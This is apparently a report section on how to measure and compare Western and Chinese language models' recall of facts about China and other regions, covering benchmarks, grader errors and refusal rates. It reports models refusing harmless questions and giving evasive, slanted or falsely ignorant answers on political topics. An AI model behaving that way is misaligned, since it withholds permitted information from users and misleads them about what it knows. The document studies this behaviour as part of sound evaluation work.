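A grading model can make large errors even when it has an answer key. Kim and Kim had both GPT-4o and people judge the same answers. When a Korean model answered in Korean, GPT-4o judged that 43% of the answers fitted Korea, while the human raters judged that 87% did. When a Japanese model answered in Korean, GPT-4o's figure was 50% and the human raters' was 33%. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the human raters accepting valid answers that weren't in the key. But GPT-4o's errors, 44 points too low in one case and 17 too high in the other, could create almost any regional gap.

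A better example is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. The study used a language model to sort 13,524 responses into refusals and non-refusals. Two people separately labelled each response in a representative sample of 390 without seeing the model's decision, and the model agreed with the final human verdict 97% of the time. A regional test should include a check like this for every combination of region and language, because a grader that is 97% accurate overall may be much worse on Chinese answers about China.

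### Questions left unanswered

Models differ a lot in how readily they admit that they don't know something. He and colleagues sort every response into correct, incorrect and *not attempted*, which means that it neither gives the full answer nor contradicts it. The table shows their results for two Western models of 2024, in per cent, with a last column calculated from them:

| | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect | Correct among attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
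|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.3 | 1.4 | 39.3 | 60.1 | 59.7 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.2 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 63.6 | 53.5 | 19.8 |

GPT-4o answered 59.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 46.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But GPT-4o attempted 98.6% of the questions, while Claude attempted only 72.6%. Claude was more accurate on the questions it attempted, at 63.6% (46.2 / 72.6) compared with 60.1% (59.3 / 98.6) for GPT-4o.

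The F-score combines the two measures. It is their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower number:

F = 2 × C × A / (C + A)

Here *C* is the percentage of all questions answered correctly, and *A* is the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. GPT-4o again scores higher, with 2 × 59.3 × 60.1 / 119.4 = 59.7, compared with 2 × 46.2 × 63.6 / 109.8 = 53.5 for Claude.

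The F-score favors guessing, though. Answering one more question raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score, which for Claude would have been a threshold of about 27%. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, as in the last column, the two models score almost the same.

GPT-4o could probably recall more of these facts than Claude, though by less than 13 points. To match GPT-4o's 59.3%, Claude would have had to get about 48% of its unanswered questions right, which seems unlikely if it skipped the ones where its confidence was lowest. The tester could check this by asking the unanswered questions again with an instruction to give a best guess.

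The same figures show how often each model gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know. Of the questions each model didn't get right, GPT-4o gave a wrong answer to 97% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 49%.

As with open-ended lists, a model that declines to answer more often about one region than another will appear to have less knowledge of that region. Testers should therefore report the percentages correct, incorrect and not attempted for each region.

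### Not knowing and not saying

Some models leave questions unanswered because their developers trained or programmed them to avoid the topic. Chinese models do this often enough on questions about Chinese politics to spoil a test.

Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, asking most of the models each question 100 times. They compiled the questions in June 2023 from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that China had censored on social media. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, ERNIE 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No GPT or Llama model refused more than 3% of the time.

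The two Chinese models in the claim behaved differently. Pan and Xu note that their version of ChatGLM came out before China's rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, but add that its academic origins might also explain its lower rate.

The researchers also counted responses that missed the key facts completely. These made up about 22% of responses from DeepSeek and 8% from BaiChuan and ChatGLM, compared with 6–10% from the models developed outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. A grader can't tell from such an answer whether the model lacked the fact or was avoiding it.

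The same goes for some of the refusals. Pan and Xu found them by searching short responses for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot", but also "I do not know". Noels and colleagues found that some responses they had counted as refusals only said that the model didn't know the person. A Chinese model might really know less about these topics, since decades of censorship have removed a lot of text about them from the Chinese internet.

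Several results suggest that ignorance isn't the main cause. On 30 less sensitive questions in the same set, the Chinese models refused much less often, and the gap between them and the other models was far smaller. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models political requests that differed only in the country named. The Chinese models refused substantially more often when the country was China than when it was foreign or fictional. These were requests for help with political activity, so the results are little evidence of what the models know, but they show that mentioning China can trigger a refusal.

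Asking questions in two languages gives the clearest evidence that a model can contain information that it doesn't output. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested GLM-Z1, a model from the makers of ChatGLM. It answered all 32 sensitive questions asked in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square. It refused three or four of the 16 questions asked in Chinese (two of Frank's tables differ), on topics it had discussed accurately in English. Pan and Xu also found more refusals in Chinese than in English, but the difference between Chinese and non-Chinese models was much larger.

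Counting only refusals misses evasive and slanted answers. Liu and colleagues found that in Chinese, models tended to deflect requests instead of refusing them openly. In Frank's test, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models attempted all 16 Chinese questions, but the grading model gave their answers the highest possible score for following the Communist Party's line. A count of refusals would make them look like the most open Chinese models in the study. Short questions about names and dates help because they leave less room for slant.

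### Western models refuse too

Western models also avoid some political topics, including American ones. Noels and colleagues asked 14 models, most of them from 2024, to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Of the responses, 3.3% were refusals and 8.8% described the wrong person or were otherwise unusable. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when the person was Chinese. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when the person was from the United States or another developed country. Baidu's ERNIE was not especially likely to refuse questions about Chinese figures, but it tended to leave things out.

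In Frank's test, Microsoft's Phi-4 had almost the same pattern of refusals as GLM-Z1, with none in English and three or four in Chinese. Frank reports that Phi-4 objected only to provocative wording, whereas Chinese models also refused plain factual questions. He then compared sensitive questions about China with parallel ones about other countries, for example pairing Tiananmen Square with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. ERNIE censored answers about China 74 percentage points more often than answers about other countries, and Amazon's Nova did so 38 points more often. For each of the leading Western models he tested, including GPT-5.4, the difference was within 10 points in either direction.

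That comparison used 32 pairs of questions. In a first attempt with only eight pairs, ERNIE scored −50 points, which would have meant that it censored the *other* countries more. With eight pairs, one changed answer moves the result by 12.5 points.

The Oversight Board tested ten models, most of them American, in March 2026 by asking for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 14% of the requests about countries that allow such criticism and 34% of those about countries that punish it, such as China and Thailand. A model that refuses to write a flyer may still state a fact, so these rates aren't comparable to Pan and Xu's. But they show that whether a Western model answers can depend on which country the request is about.

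*InfoOps Bench* (2026) used 50 factual claims critical of China to separate political filtering from general caution. Claude Opus 5 complied more often with requests involving these claims (83%) than with those involving benign ones (70%). For 10 of the 19 models tested, the compliance rate was less than 10 points lower for the claims about China than for other political claims.

### How refusals distort the comparison

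Suppose a Chinese model and a Western model each know the answers to 70% of the questions about China and 70% of those about Europe. The Chinese model refuses 20% of the questions about China, whether or not it knows the answer. If the tester counts these refusals as ignorance, the Chinese model scores 56% on China and 70% on Europe. The difference of gaps is (56 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −14 points, so the Chinese model appears to know less about China than about Europe.

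Leaving out the refused questions restores the score to 70%, but only because the refusals in this example fall evenly on known and unknown facts. If the model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and could have answered all 20, it gets 50 of the remaining 80 right, or 62.5%. Such a pattern is quite possible, because the events a government censors are often famous.

Political filtering probably makes both the Western-centric and the China-centric patterns look weaker than they are. DeepSeek and Qwen refuse questions about Chinese political figures, and Gemini refuses questions about American ones, which lowers each model's score for its home region. A test that found no China-centric pattern might have found one if it had left out political questions.

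The safest course is to keep politically sensitive questions out of the main score and report them separately. Models can still refuse questions that seem harmless. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because of a nearby inscription praising Mao. If any model refuses a question in the main test, the tester should drop that question for every model, so that all are scored on the same questions, and report the scores with and without it. Asking the question again in another language can show whether the model has the fact.

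### Settings to record

The report of a test should give the date and the exact version of the model, such as gpt-4-1106-preview, which Shafayat and colleagues used, rather than just "GPT-4" or "ERNIE". It should also say whether the tester used the company's app, its programming interface or a downloaded copy, because these can have different filters. Noels and colleagues had to rerun all their Gemini questions after realising that their data came from a version with nearly all its safety filters off, which ordinary users of the app don't get. Pan and Xu used programming interfaces, but in manual tests they found that Baidu's chatbot could also shut down a whole conversation and erase it.

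Web search has to be off, or the test no longer measures closed-book recall. When He and colleagues supplied search results, GPT-4o's lead over a very small Qwen model fell from 42.4 points to 9.3. Apps may search without being asked, so it is safer to use the programming interface and confirm that search is off.

The system prompt, a hidden instruction that comes before the user's question, can change how often a model guesses or refuses. The Oversight Board used the same one throughout: "You are a helpful assistant. Follow the user's instructions exactly." It also recorded the temperature (how random the choice of words is), where the computers were and which country the questions came from. For models that can "think" before answering, testers should also record the amount of thinking, because these models recall many more facts when they think.

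Because a model's output is partly random, it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. The Oversight Board asked every question five times. For a recall test, a few runs are probably enough, and the tester should average them for each question before calculating the margin of error. Asking one question about a bridge in Chongqing five times gives a better estimate of how often the model gets that question right, but it doesn't count as asking five questions about China.

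## Comparing Western and Chinese models on knowledge of China

The best evidence on how much Western and Chinese models know about China comes from Chinese SimpleQA, a short-answer test that He and colleagues published in 2024. They ran it on 41 models, including GPT-4 and three from the makers of ChatGLM, and scored questions about Chinese culture separately. ERNIE was not among them, so its results have to come from other tests.

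### From 10,000 questions to 3,000

He et al. collected text from Wikipedia and other sources and had GPT-4o write about 10,000 questions and answers from it. They tested the questions on two American models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, and two Chinese ones, Qwen2.5-72B and GLM-4-Plus, and removed the 37% that all four answered correctly. GPT-4o then checked that each remaining question had a single answer that would not change over time, and that Google and Bing results supported it. These checks removed another 2,840 questions. Finally, two people separately looked up each answer, each giving at least two web pages as evidence, and a third person settled disagreements. They kept only the questions for which the human answer matched GPT-4o's, which left about 3,000.

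Even a mixed filter like this one lowers the scores of its four models relative to other models. The filter included GLM-4-Plus but not GPT-4, so the results probably understate GLM-4-Plus's lead a little.

Every question is in Chinese, but only 323 of them, or 11%, are on the topic "Chinese culture". The rest fall under humanities, society, natural science, engineering and technology, or "life, art and culture". He and colleagues gave GPT-4o examples of good questions, including one about the score of the penalty shoot-out in the 2022 World Cup final and one about the year China joined the World Trade Organization. The second example suggests that the other topics probably contain some questions about China too. A model's score on the whole test mostly reflects how well it recalls facts of all kinds when asked in Chinese.

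### GPT-4 and the GLM models

The table gives F-scores for GPT-4, two ChatGLM models and ByteDance's Doubao-pro, which had the highest score on Chinese culture. The last two columns are calculated from these scores.

| Model | Chinese culture | Whole test | Gap | Difference of gaps from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25.2 | 47.4 | −22.2 | |
| GLM-4-Plus | 56.5 | 60.9 | −4.4 | +17.8 |
| Doubao-pro | 61.8 | 65.3 | −3.5 | +18.7 |
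| ChatGLM3-6B | 12.1 | 12.0 | +0.1 | +22.3 |

Some Chinese models know more about China than GPT-4 does, but not all. On Chinese culture, GLM-4-Plus scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, and Doubao-pro scored higher still. ChatGLM3-6B, a small model with 6 billion parameters, scored less than half as high as GPT-4.

None of the three models is China-centric in the sense of knowing more about China than about other things. Only four of the 27 Chinese models in the test scored higher on Chinese culture than on the whole test, by at most 2.2 points. But the questions about Chinese culture may be harder than the rest.

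The difference of gaps allows for that. GPT-4 fell 22.2 points from the whole test to Chinese culture, and GLM-4-Plus fell 4.4:

(56.5 − 60.9) − (25.2 − 47.4) = 17.8

The margin of error is roughly 8 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. ChatGLM3-6B has the largest difference, but this means little because a model that scores 12 overall cannot score 22 points lower on Chinese culture. Ratios avoid this problem. GPT-4's score on Chinese culture was 53% of its overall score, compared with 93% for GLM-4-Plus.

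GPT-4 scored between 50.6 and 54.0 on four of the other topics, all in Chinese, so it could understand and answer questions in the language. Its low score on Chinese culture was therefore probably not just due to poor Chinese. It might have done better on that topic in English, but that seems unlikely because much more has been written about Chinese culture in Chinese.

A more serious weakness is that the comparison uses the whole test as its baseline, not questions about another region. The whole test includes the Chinese culture questions and an unknown number of others about China, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are. Using natural science as the baseline instead raises the difference between GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4 slightly, to 19.1 points, though natural science questions don't test knowledge of Europe either. The scores are good evidence that GPT-4 was unusually weak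 on Chinese culture, but they don't show whether it was unusually strong on Europe.

### The same pattern in other models

GPT-4 was typical of Western models. He and colleagues list 17 models as closed-source, most of which outsiders can't download. The nine Western models in this group scored an average of 20.9 points lower on Chinese culture than on the whole test, while the eight Chinese models scored an average of 6.5 points lower.

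The clearest case is OpenAI's o1-preview, which came first overall, next to Doubao-pro, which came second:

| Topic | o1-preview | Doubao-pro |
|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Engineering and technology | 72.4 | 69.0 |
| Life, art and culture | 65.0 | 56.1 |
| Society | 73.5 | 64.2 |
| Natural science | 72.3 | 70.4 |
| Chinese culture | 45.7 | 61.8 |

Doubao-pro trailed on five topics and led by 16.1 points on the sixth. A reversal like this is stronger evidence than a lead that changes only in size. Hard questions lower every model's score, and scores near 100 leave less room for a lead, but neither effect can turn one model's lead into the other's. The two models also left similar shares of the test unanswered (12.2% and 10.3%), so a difference in how often they answered probably doesn't explain the result.

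A developer's home country is far from a perfect guide to how well its model knows China, though. Baichuan3-turbo, a Chinese model available in 2024, fell by 15.0 points on Chinese culture, almost exactly as much as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini also answered more of the Chinese culture questions correctly (41.4 against 32.3).

All these results are for closed-book recall. Giving models search results greatly narrowed the gaps between them, and nearly every model He and colleagues tested this way did better than GPT-4o did without search results. The researchers don't break these results down by topic, but I would expect a model's origin to matter much less when a chatbot searches the web, as long as the search finds Chinese sources.

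### ERNIE on ancient China

Two tests from early 2024 compare ERNIE and a GLM model with GPT-4. *AC-EVAL* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) has 3,245 multiple-choice questions about China before the twentieth century. Students and language experts compiled them from old texts, reference books and exams, and the experts reworded the exam questions in case the originals were in the models' training data.

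About two thirds of the test is language exercises, such as translating a passage or punctuating an old text. The remaining 1,014 questions are closer to a test of recall. They cover historical events, geography, customs, art (for example, which famous painting Gu Hongzhong made), philosophy and religion. The table shows the results for these questions without worked examples in the prompt. The second column corrects for guessing among four options, using the formula given earlier.

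| Model | Correct (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 77.5 | 70.1 |
| GLM-4 | 76.6 | 68.8 |
| ERNIE-Bot | 68.8 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 54.8 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 58.0 | 44.1 |

ERNIE-Bot 4.0 beat GPT-4 by 11 points, or about 15 after the correction. The older ERNIE-Bot beat GPT-4 by less than 3 points before the correction, which could be chance. ChatGLM3-6B was again well behind GPT-4. ERNIE-Bot 4.0 led GPT-4 by 19 points on the exercises with long texts, so the test's overall average exaggerates how much more ERNIE-Bot 4.0 knew about history.

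AC-EVAL covers only ancient China, so it can't show whether ERNIE was better at Chinese history in particular or at multiple-choice questions in Chinese generally. Wei and colleagues point out that GPT models had often ranked first on earlier, broader tests in Chinese. This suggests that the GPT models' weakness was specific to ancient China, but those tests used different questions and sometimes different models.

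### ERNIE on school subjects

*E-EVAL* (Hou, Ao and colleagues, 2024) compares Chinese and Western models on 4,351 multiple-choice questions from Chinese homework and local mock exams, covering primary to high school. ERNIE-Bot 4.0 averaged 85.5%, GPT-4 70.6% and ChatGLM3-6B 57.6%.

ERNIE's lead had little to do with China. It beat GPT-4 by 15.4 points in arts subjects and by 14.4 in sciences, a difference of only one point. The results for individual high school subjects are even less favourable to the claim:

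| High school subject | GPT-4 | ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | ERNIE's lead | ChatGLM3-6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 78.2 | 90.8 | 12.6 | 68.5 |
| Geography | 78.8 | 88.8 | 10.0 | 57.0 |
| Politics | 65.5 | 88.6 | 23.1 | 70.1 |
| Chinese | 39.3 | 74.9 | 35.6 | 40.5 |
| Physics | 61.5 | 84.7 | 23.2 | 52.1 |
| Chemistry | 59.0 | 86.9 | 27.9 | 51.1 |

ERNIE's lead over GPT-4 in physics and chemistry was about twice its lead in history and geography, partly because GPT-4 did well in history and geography and left less room for improvement. But even as a share of GPT-4's errors, ERNIE's lead was no bigger in those two subjects than in the sciences. Chemistry is the same everywhere, so ERNIE's lead may come from training on a lot of Chinese school material, or from being better at Chinese exam questions generally.

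In politics and Chinese, however, ERNIE led by a wide margin, and even ChatGLM3-6B scored slightly higher than GPT-4. High school politics in China includes a good deal of official doctrine, and the Chinese papers test reading and language as well as literature, so neither subject tests only factual recall. History isn't an ideal test of knowledge of China either, because Chinese pupils also study world history. E-EVAL therefore leaves open whether ERNIE was especially good at recalling facts about China, but it shows that a lead on questions from China can have another cause.

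### Pairing Chinese questions with global ones

*Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning of LLMs* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents CHARM, a test with 900 questions that rely on common knowledge worldwide and 900 that rely on common knowledge in China. Both halves use the same seven tasks. In one task, the model has to spot sentences that pair a person with something from the wrong era. In another, it judges whether a sentence about a famous athlete is plausible. The Chinese half uses Chinese subjects, such as dynasties, singers, athletes and places.

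A model can get these reasoning questions wrong even if it can recall the facts. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote 759 more questions that directly test recall of the facts behind four of the Chinese tasks. If a model can't give the date a dynasty ended, its failure to spot an anachronism involving that dynasty probably comes from missing knowledge. The researchers tested seven models that mainly use English, including GPT-4, and twelve aimed at Chinese, including ChatGLM3. Some models reasoned badly because they hadn't memorised enough Chinese common knowledge, while others recalled about as much as each other but differed in how well they reasoned with it.

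A regional recall test could copy this design, but CHARM can't show whether the claim is true. Its direct recall questions cover only China, so they can't be used to compare recall between regions. Its global questions also aren't limited to Western knowledge. Some of them are translated from public English tests, which models may have been trained on, whereas Sun and colleagues wrote most of the Chinese questions by hand. This difference could make a model look worse on China than it is.

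### A culture quiz for newer models

*The performances of the Chinese and U.S. Large Language Models* compares six Chinese models, including the much newer ERNIE 5.0 preview, with four American models. The researchers turned off web search and thinking and asked 629 questions about traditional Chinese culture. On average, the Chinese models outscored the American models by 6.5 points on the 456 multiple-choice questions, 10.7 points on the 144 fill-in-the-blank questions and 16.4 points on the 29 short-answer questions.

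I don't put much weight on the sizes of these leads. The questions come from a 2018 student contest and were available on GitHub, so the models may have been trained on them. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, got every multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank question right, which could mean that it had seen the questions in training or that they were easy. Most of the other models scored above 90% on the multiple-choice part, which left little room for differences between them.

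The gap looks larger in the short-answer part, where Kimi K2 scored 83% and GPT-5.1 scored 21%, but there were only 29 questions, so these scores represent 24 and 6 correct answers. Marking was also strict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost a point because both markers considered its answer about the imperial calendar too brief, although they don't appear to have found an error in it. A model that tends to give short answers would do badly under these rules regardless of what it knew.

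The researchers also pasted in whole sets of questions at once, except for models that couldn't handle so much text, which means one question could give away the answer to another. The quiz is still some evidence that Chinese models were ahead on traditional culture at the end of 2025, especially on poetry, literary classics and historical figures, where the American models did worst. It had no questions on other subjects, so it can't show whether the lead was specific to China. ERNIE, too, was among the seven models that failed a question about the four great tragedies of the Yuan dynasty.

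### A crossover between English and Chinese tests

Chinese SimpleQA is modelled on SimpleQA, OpenAI's English test of 4,326 short questions. Many developers report both scores, so the pair can look like a measure of Western-centric and China-centric knowledge. He et al. found that some models ranked very differently on the two tests. Doubao-pro rose from 12th on the English test to 2nd on the Chinese one, and GPT-4 fell from 3rd to 9th, while o1-preview came first on both.

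DeepSeek (2024), in the technical report on its V3 model, gives these percentages of correct answers:

| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.4 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.1 | 48.4 |

GPT-4o led DeepSeek-V3 by 13.3 points in English but trailed it by 5.5 in Chinese, another crossover. DeepSeek attributes the crossover to the larger share of training devoted to Chinese knowledge. Qwen2.5-72B did not overtake any Western model in the table, but it came much closer in Chinese, where it trailed Llama by 2 points, compared with 8 in English.

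The two tests differ in both language and subject, so DeepSeek-V3 may have known more about China or may just have been better at recalling facts of any kind in Chinese. The topic scores from He and colleagues help separate these explanations for the previous version, DeepSeek-V2.5. In Chinese, it trailed GPT-4o by 3 to 9 points on all five general topics but led by 11 on Chinese culture, so its advantage came from the subject rather than the language. V3's lead on the whole test is too large to come from Chinese culture alone, so it must also have improved on other topics. Even a 40-point lead over GPT-4o on the 323 culture questions would have added only about 4 points to its overall score.

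### The leading models of 2026

By 2026, an American model led on the Chinese test too. DeepSeek (2026) compares six leading models in its DeepSeek-V4 report, using Chinese SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, a revised version of the English test. The table also includes DeepSeek's smaller model, V4-Flash.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | Chinese SimpleQA | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
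| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.6 | 85.9 | 10.3 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.9 | 84.4 | 26.5 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1 | 78.9 | 44.8 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.3 | 76.8 | 31.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46.2 | 76.4 | 30.2 | 3.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 36.9 | 75.9 | 39.0 | 5.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38.1 | 75.0 | 36.9 | 4.9 |

Gemini came first in both languages. GLM-5.1, from the makers of ChatGLM, scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in Chinese. Among these models, it is no longer true that Chinese models recall more than Western ones when asked in Chinese.

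It is much harder to tell whether the Chinese models are *relatively* better at the Chinese test. Every model scored higher on it than on the English one, so it is easier for them. Gemini scored 75.6% on the English test, so it could not have gained 39 points, as Kimi did. Judged by the gap between its two scores, GPT-5.4 would be 21 points more China-centric than Gemini, though both are American.

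The last column is meant to reduce this problem by using odds, the number of questions a model gets right for each one it doesn't. Gemini's odds were 3.1 on the English test (75.6 / 24.4) and 6.1 on the Chinese test (85.9 / 14.1), so they doubled. Kimi's and GLM's rose about fivefold, and GPT-5.4's and Claude's about fourfold. By this measure, Kimi and GLM gain slightly more on the Chinese test than the American models do, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gains no more than GPT-5.4.

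The results for the two DeepSeek models are a reason not to infer much from either column. The same company trained both models on nearly the same amount of text, yet their gaps differ by 18.3 points, more than the 17.8 points between GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4 on Chinese culture. Flash is much smaller, which seems to have lowered its score far more on the English test than on the Chinese one, perhaps because the English test covers more obscure facts. A small model from any country might therefore look China-centric on these two tests.

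Scores also depend on how much a model thinks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 75.8% on Chinese SimpleQA with thinking turned off, about the same as Kimi, GPT-5.4 and Claude with thinking on, and 84.4% at its maximum thinking setting. Its lead over those models therefore depends on how long each was allowed to think, and different companies' settings are difficult to match.

The report gives no separate scores for Chinese culture, so GPT-5.4 may still have the weakness that GPT-4 had in 2024. If GPT-5.4 scored 20 points lower than a Chinese model on the 323 culture questions and the same on everything else, its score on the whole test would be only about 2 points lower. Anyone with access to the models could check for this weakness by running those 323 questions again. The result would need some caution, because the test has been public since 2024 and newer training data may include it.

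### Different kinds of Chinese

The results of a test of "knowledge of China" can also depend on which Chinese-speaking places it includes. *RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,607 questions about expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Each question describes a conversation containing a local idiom, slang term or polite phrase, and the model has to select every interpretation that fits. This tests knowledge of what words mean in a particular place, which is related to, but different from, recalling facts about it.

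| Accuracy (%) | Mainland China | Taiwan | Hong Kong | Singapore | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 61.5 | 57.7 | 71.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 78.8 | 81.9 | 80.8 | 42.7 | 73.6 |
| GLM-4-32B | 66.0 | 71.8 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 68.3 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 58.3 | 67.7 | 52.9 | 28.4 | 51.9 |
| Average of 11 models | 58.1 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 31.5 | 54.2 |
| People | 85.6 | 83.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 | 78.1 |

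The human scores suggest that the questions were about equally hard for each place. People scored only 6 points lower on Singapore than on mainland China, whereas the models averaged 27 points lower. The Hong Kong questions were also difficult for most models. Many of them use Cantonese words and grammar, which Zheng and colleagues suggest may be less common in Chinese text on the web.

GPT-5.1 scored 2.2 points higher than DeepSeek-V3.1 on mainland China, which is within the margin of error. DeepSeek led by 19.3 points on Hong Kong and trailed by 15.0 on Singapore. DeepSeek would therefore appear clearly ahead on China if Hong Kong were included, but not if only the mainland were tested. The ERNIE and GLM versions in this test did worse than GPT-5.1 everywhere, but they are small models that anyone can download, so their scores are little evidence of how Baidu's or Zhipu's best models would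 do.

Models knew some of the facts they had failed to recall when asked plainly. When Zheng and colleagues told five of the models to answer as an expert on the region, accuracy rose in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and place. The average gain was almost 4 points for Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia and about 1 point for mainland China. A single plain question may therefore underestimate models' knowledge of the smaller Chinese-speaking places more than their knowledge of the mainland.

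## Comparing recall across the rest of the world

The other half of the claim is that Western models recall most about Europe and North America. Checking this requires scores for many countries, preferably from both Western and Chinese models. Researchers have published several such tests since 2024. Most of the Chinese models tested are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the evidence on how well Chinese models recall facts about other countries comes largely from Qwen.

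### News events and everyday life

In *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) tested recall of news events in 22 countries. They collected the news articles cited on Wikipedia's pages of notable events for each country and year from 2015 to early 2025, and had DeepSeek-V3 write 17,370 questions in English from them. In April 2025 they tested three models from OpenAI, two from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, one from Meta, one from the French company Mistral, and two Qwen models.

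For 12 of the 22 countries, scores were at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of Congo was among the countries furthest behind. Timing explains some of this. About 78% of the questions about Congo concern events from 2023 onwards, compared with 31% of those about the United States, and training for most of the models ended in 2023. But when Almeida and colleagues counted only earlier events, nine countries still trailed by 20 points or more, and the largest gap was 40. (Congo's own score on earlier events is very imprecise, because it comes from only 31 questions in English.)

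The imbalance appeared in every model, including both Qwen models. On the earlier events, a country's average score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its total GDP, a measure on which China and India rank high. The correlation was 0.55 with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and only 0.15 with population.

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used questions written by people from 16 countries and regions rather than taken from encyclopedias. The 500 questions covered food, sport, family, school, holidays and work, and included what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. Usually five people from each place answered the questions, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. This tests knowledge of customs more than facts about named entities.

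Sixteen models, answering in the main language of each place, averaged 79% on the United States, 69% on Spain, 51% on Iran, 42% on North Korea, 21% on northern Nigeria and 12% on Ethiopia. The models' poor Amharic accounts for some of Ethiopia's low score, since models generally did better in English on places with less widely written languages. But they also scored higher on the better-documented countries in a multiple-choice version that was entirely in English.

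Among pairs of countries that share a language, GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, but only 4 points lower on Mexico than on Spain. Language can't explain the Korean gap, and neither Korea is Western. The obvious difference is that far more has been written online about daily life in the South. Human reviewers checked a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers about North Korea and found that most described South Korean life instead.

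Myung and colleagues also found that models did well on their developers' own cultures. Qwen1.5-72B had the highest score of any model on China. HyperCLOVA X, from the South Korean company Naver, did about as well as GPT-4 in Korean and beat it on North Korea. The Qwen result supports the claim that a Chinese model can know more about China than Western models do, but it doesn't show that Qwen knew more about China than about the United States.

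### Chinese models outside China

The most direct comparison is *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026), which tested 30 downloadable models on 8,640 multiple-choice questions from a French quiz website. A Llama model labeled each question with the continent it was about. The table compares three models of similar size on five continents, leaving out Australia, which had only 66 questions.

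| Correct (%) | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (China) | 54 | 52 | 50 | 58 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B (United States) | 73 | 69 | 65 | 74 | 73 |
| EuroLLM-22B (Europe) | 59 | 66 | 55 | 59 | 59 |
| *Number of questions* | *1,955* | *198* | *4,288* | *341* | *690* |

Qwen trails Google's Gemma by 15 to 19 points in all five regions, so the two models' scores vary by region in nearly the same way. Qwen scored 7 points higher on Asia than on Europe and Gemma scored 8 points higher, so the difference of gaps is −1 point. Relative to Gemma, Qwen shows no special strength on Asia. But Asia is much broader than China, and the test could have missed an advantage limited to questions about China.

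Of these five continents, all three models scored lowest on Europe, even the European model. Mosolova and Seddah explain that many of the European questions are about topics such as French cheeses, Belgian beers and long-forgotten comedians, whereas the African ones include Ancient Egypt and famous cities. A French quiz covers Europe in much more detail than Africa, so these scores don't show that models know Africa better.

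Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters showed some home advantage, in that each continent's models tended to do relatively well on questions about that continent. Including larger models made the pattern less clear.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (October 2026) tested much newer and stronger models and also found little difference between Chinese models and others. They asked for lists of three to ten facts, such as the songs for which Bruno Mars received a particular award nomination. As mentioned earlier, scores were low on Africa and Asia, and this was true of all eight model families, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Scores were highest on the Americas, with Europe close behind. The questions were all in English, which may have understated the Chinese models' recall of facts about Asia.

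The overall scores in that test mostly reflect its large share of questions about North America. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.4 scored 36.5, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 35.0, DeepSeek V3.1 scored 29.3 and the best Qwen model scored 24.8. These scores are consistent with the idea that Western models recall facts about North America better, but GPT-5.4 and Claude could equally be stronger models in general, since Europe's Mistral Large 3 scored only 25.7.

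### Rankings that conflict

Studies disagree about which regions models know best, even when they test only Western models:

| Study and type of question | Among the strongest | Among the weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Almeida and colleagues: news events | United States | DR Congo |
| Myung and colleagues: everyday life | United States, Britain | Ethiopia, northern Nigeria |
| Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran: lists | South and North America | Africa, Asia |
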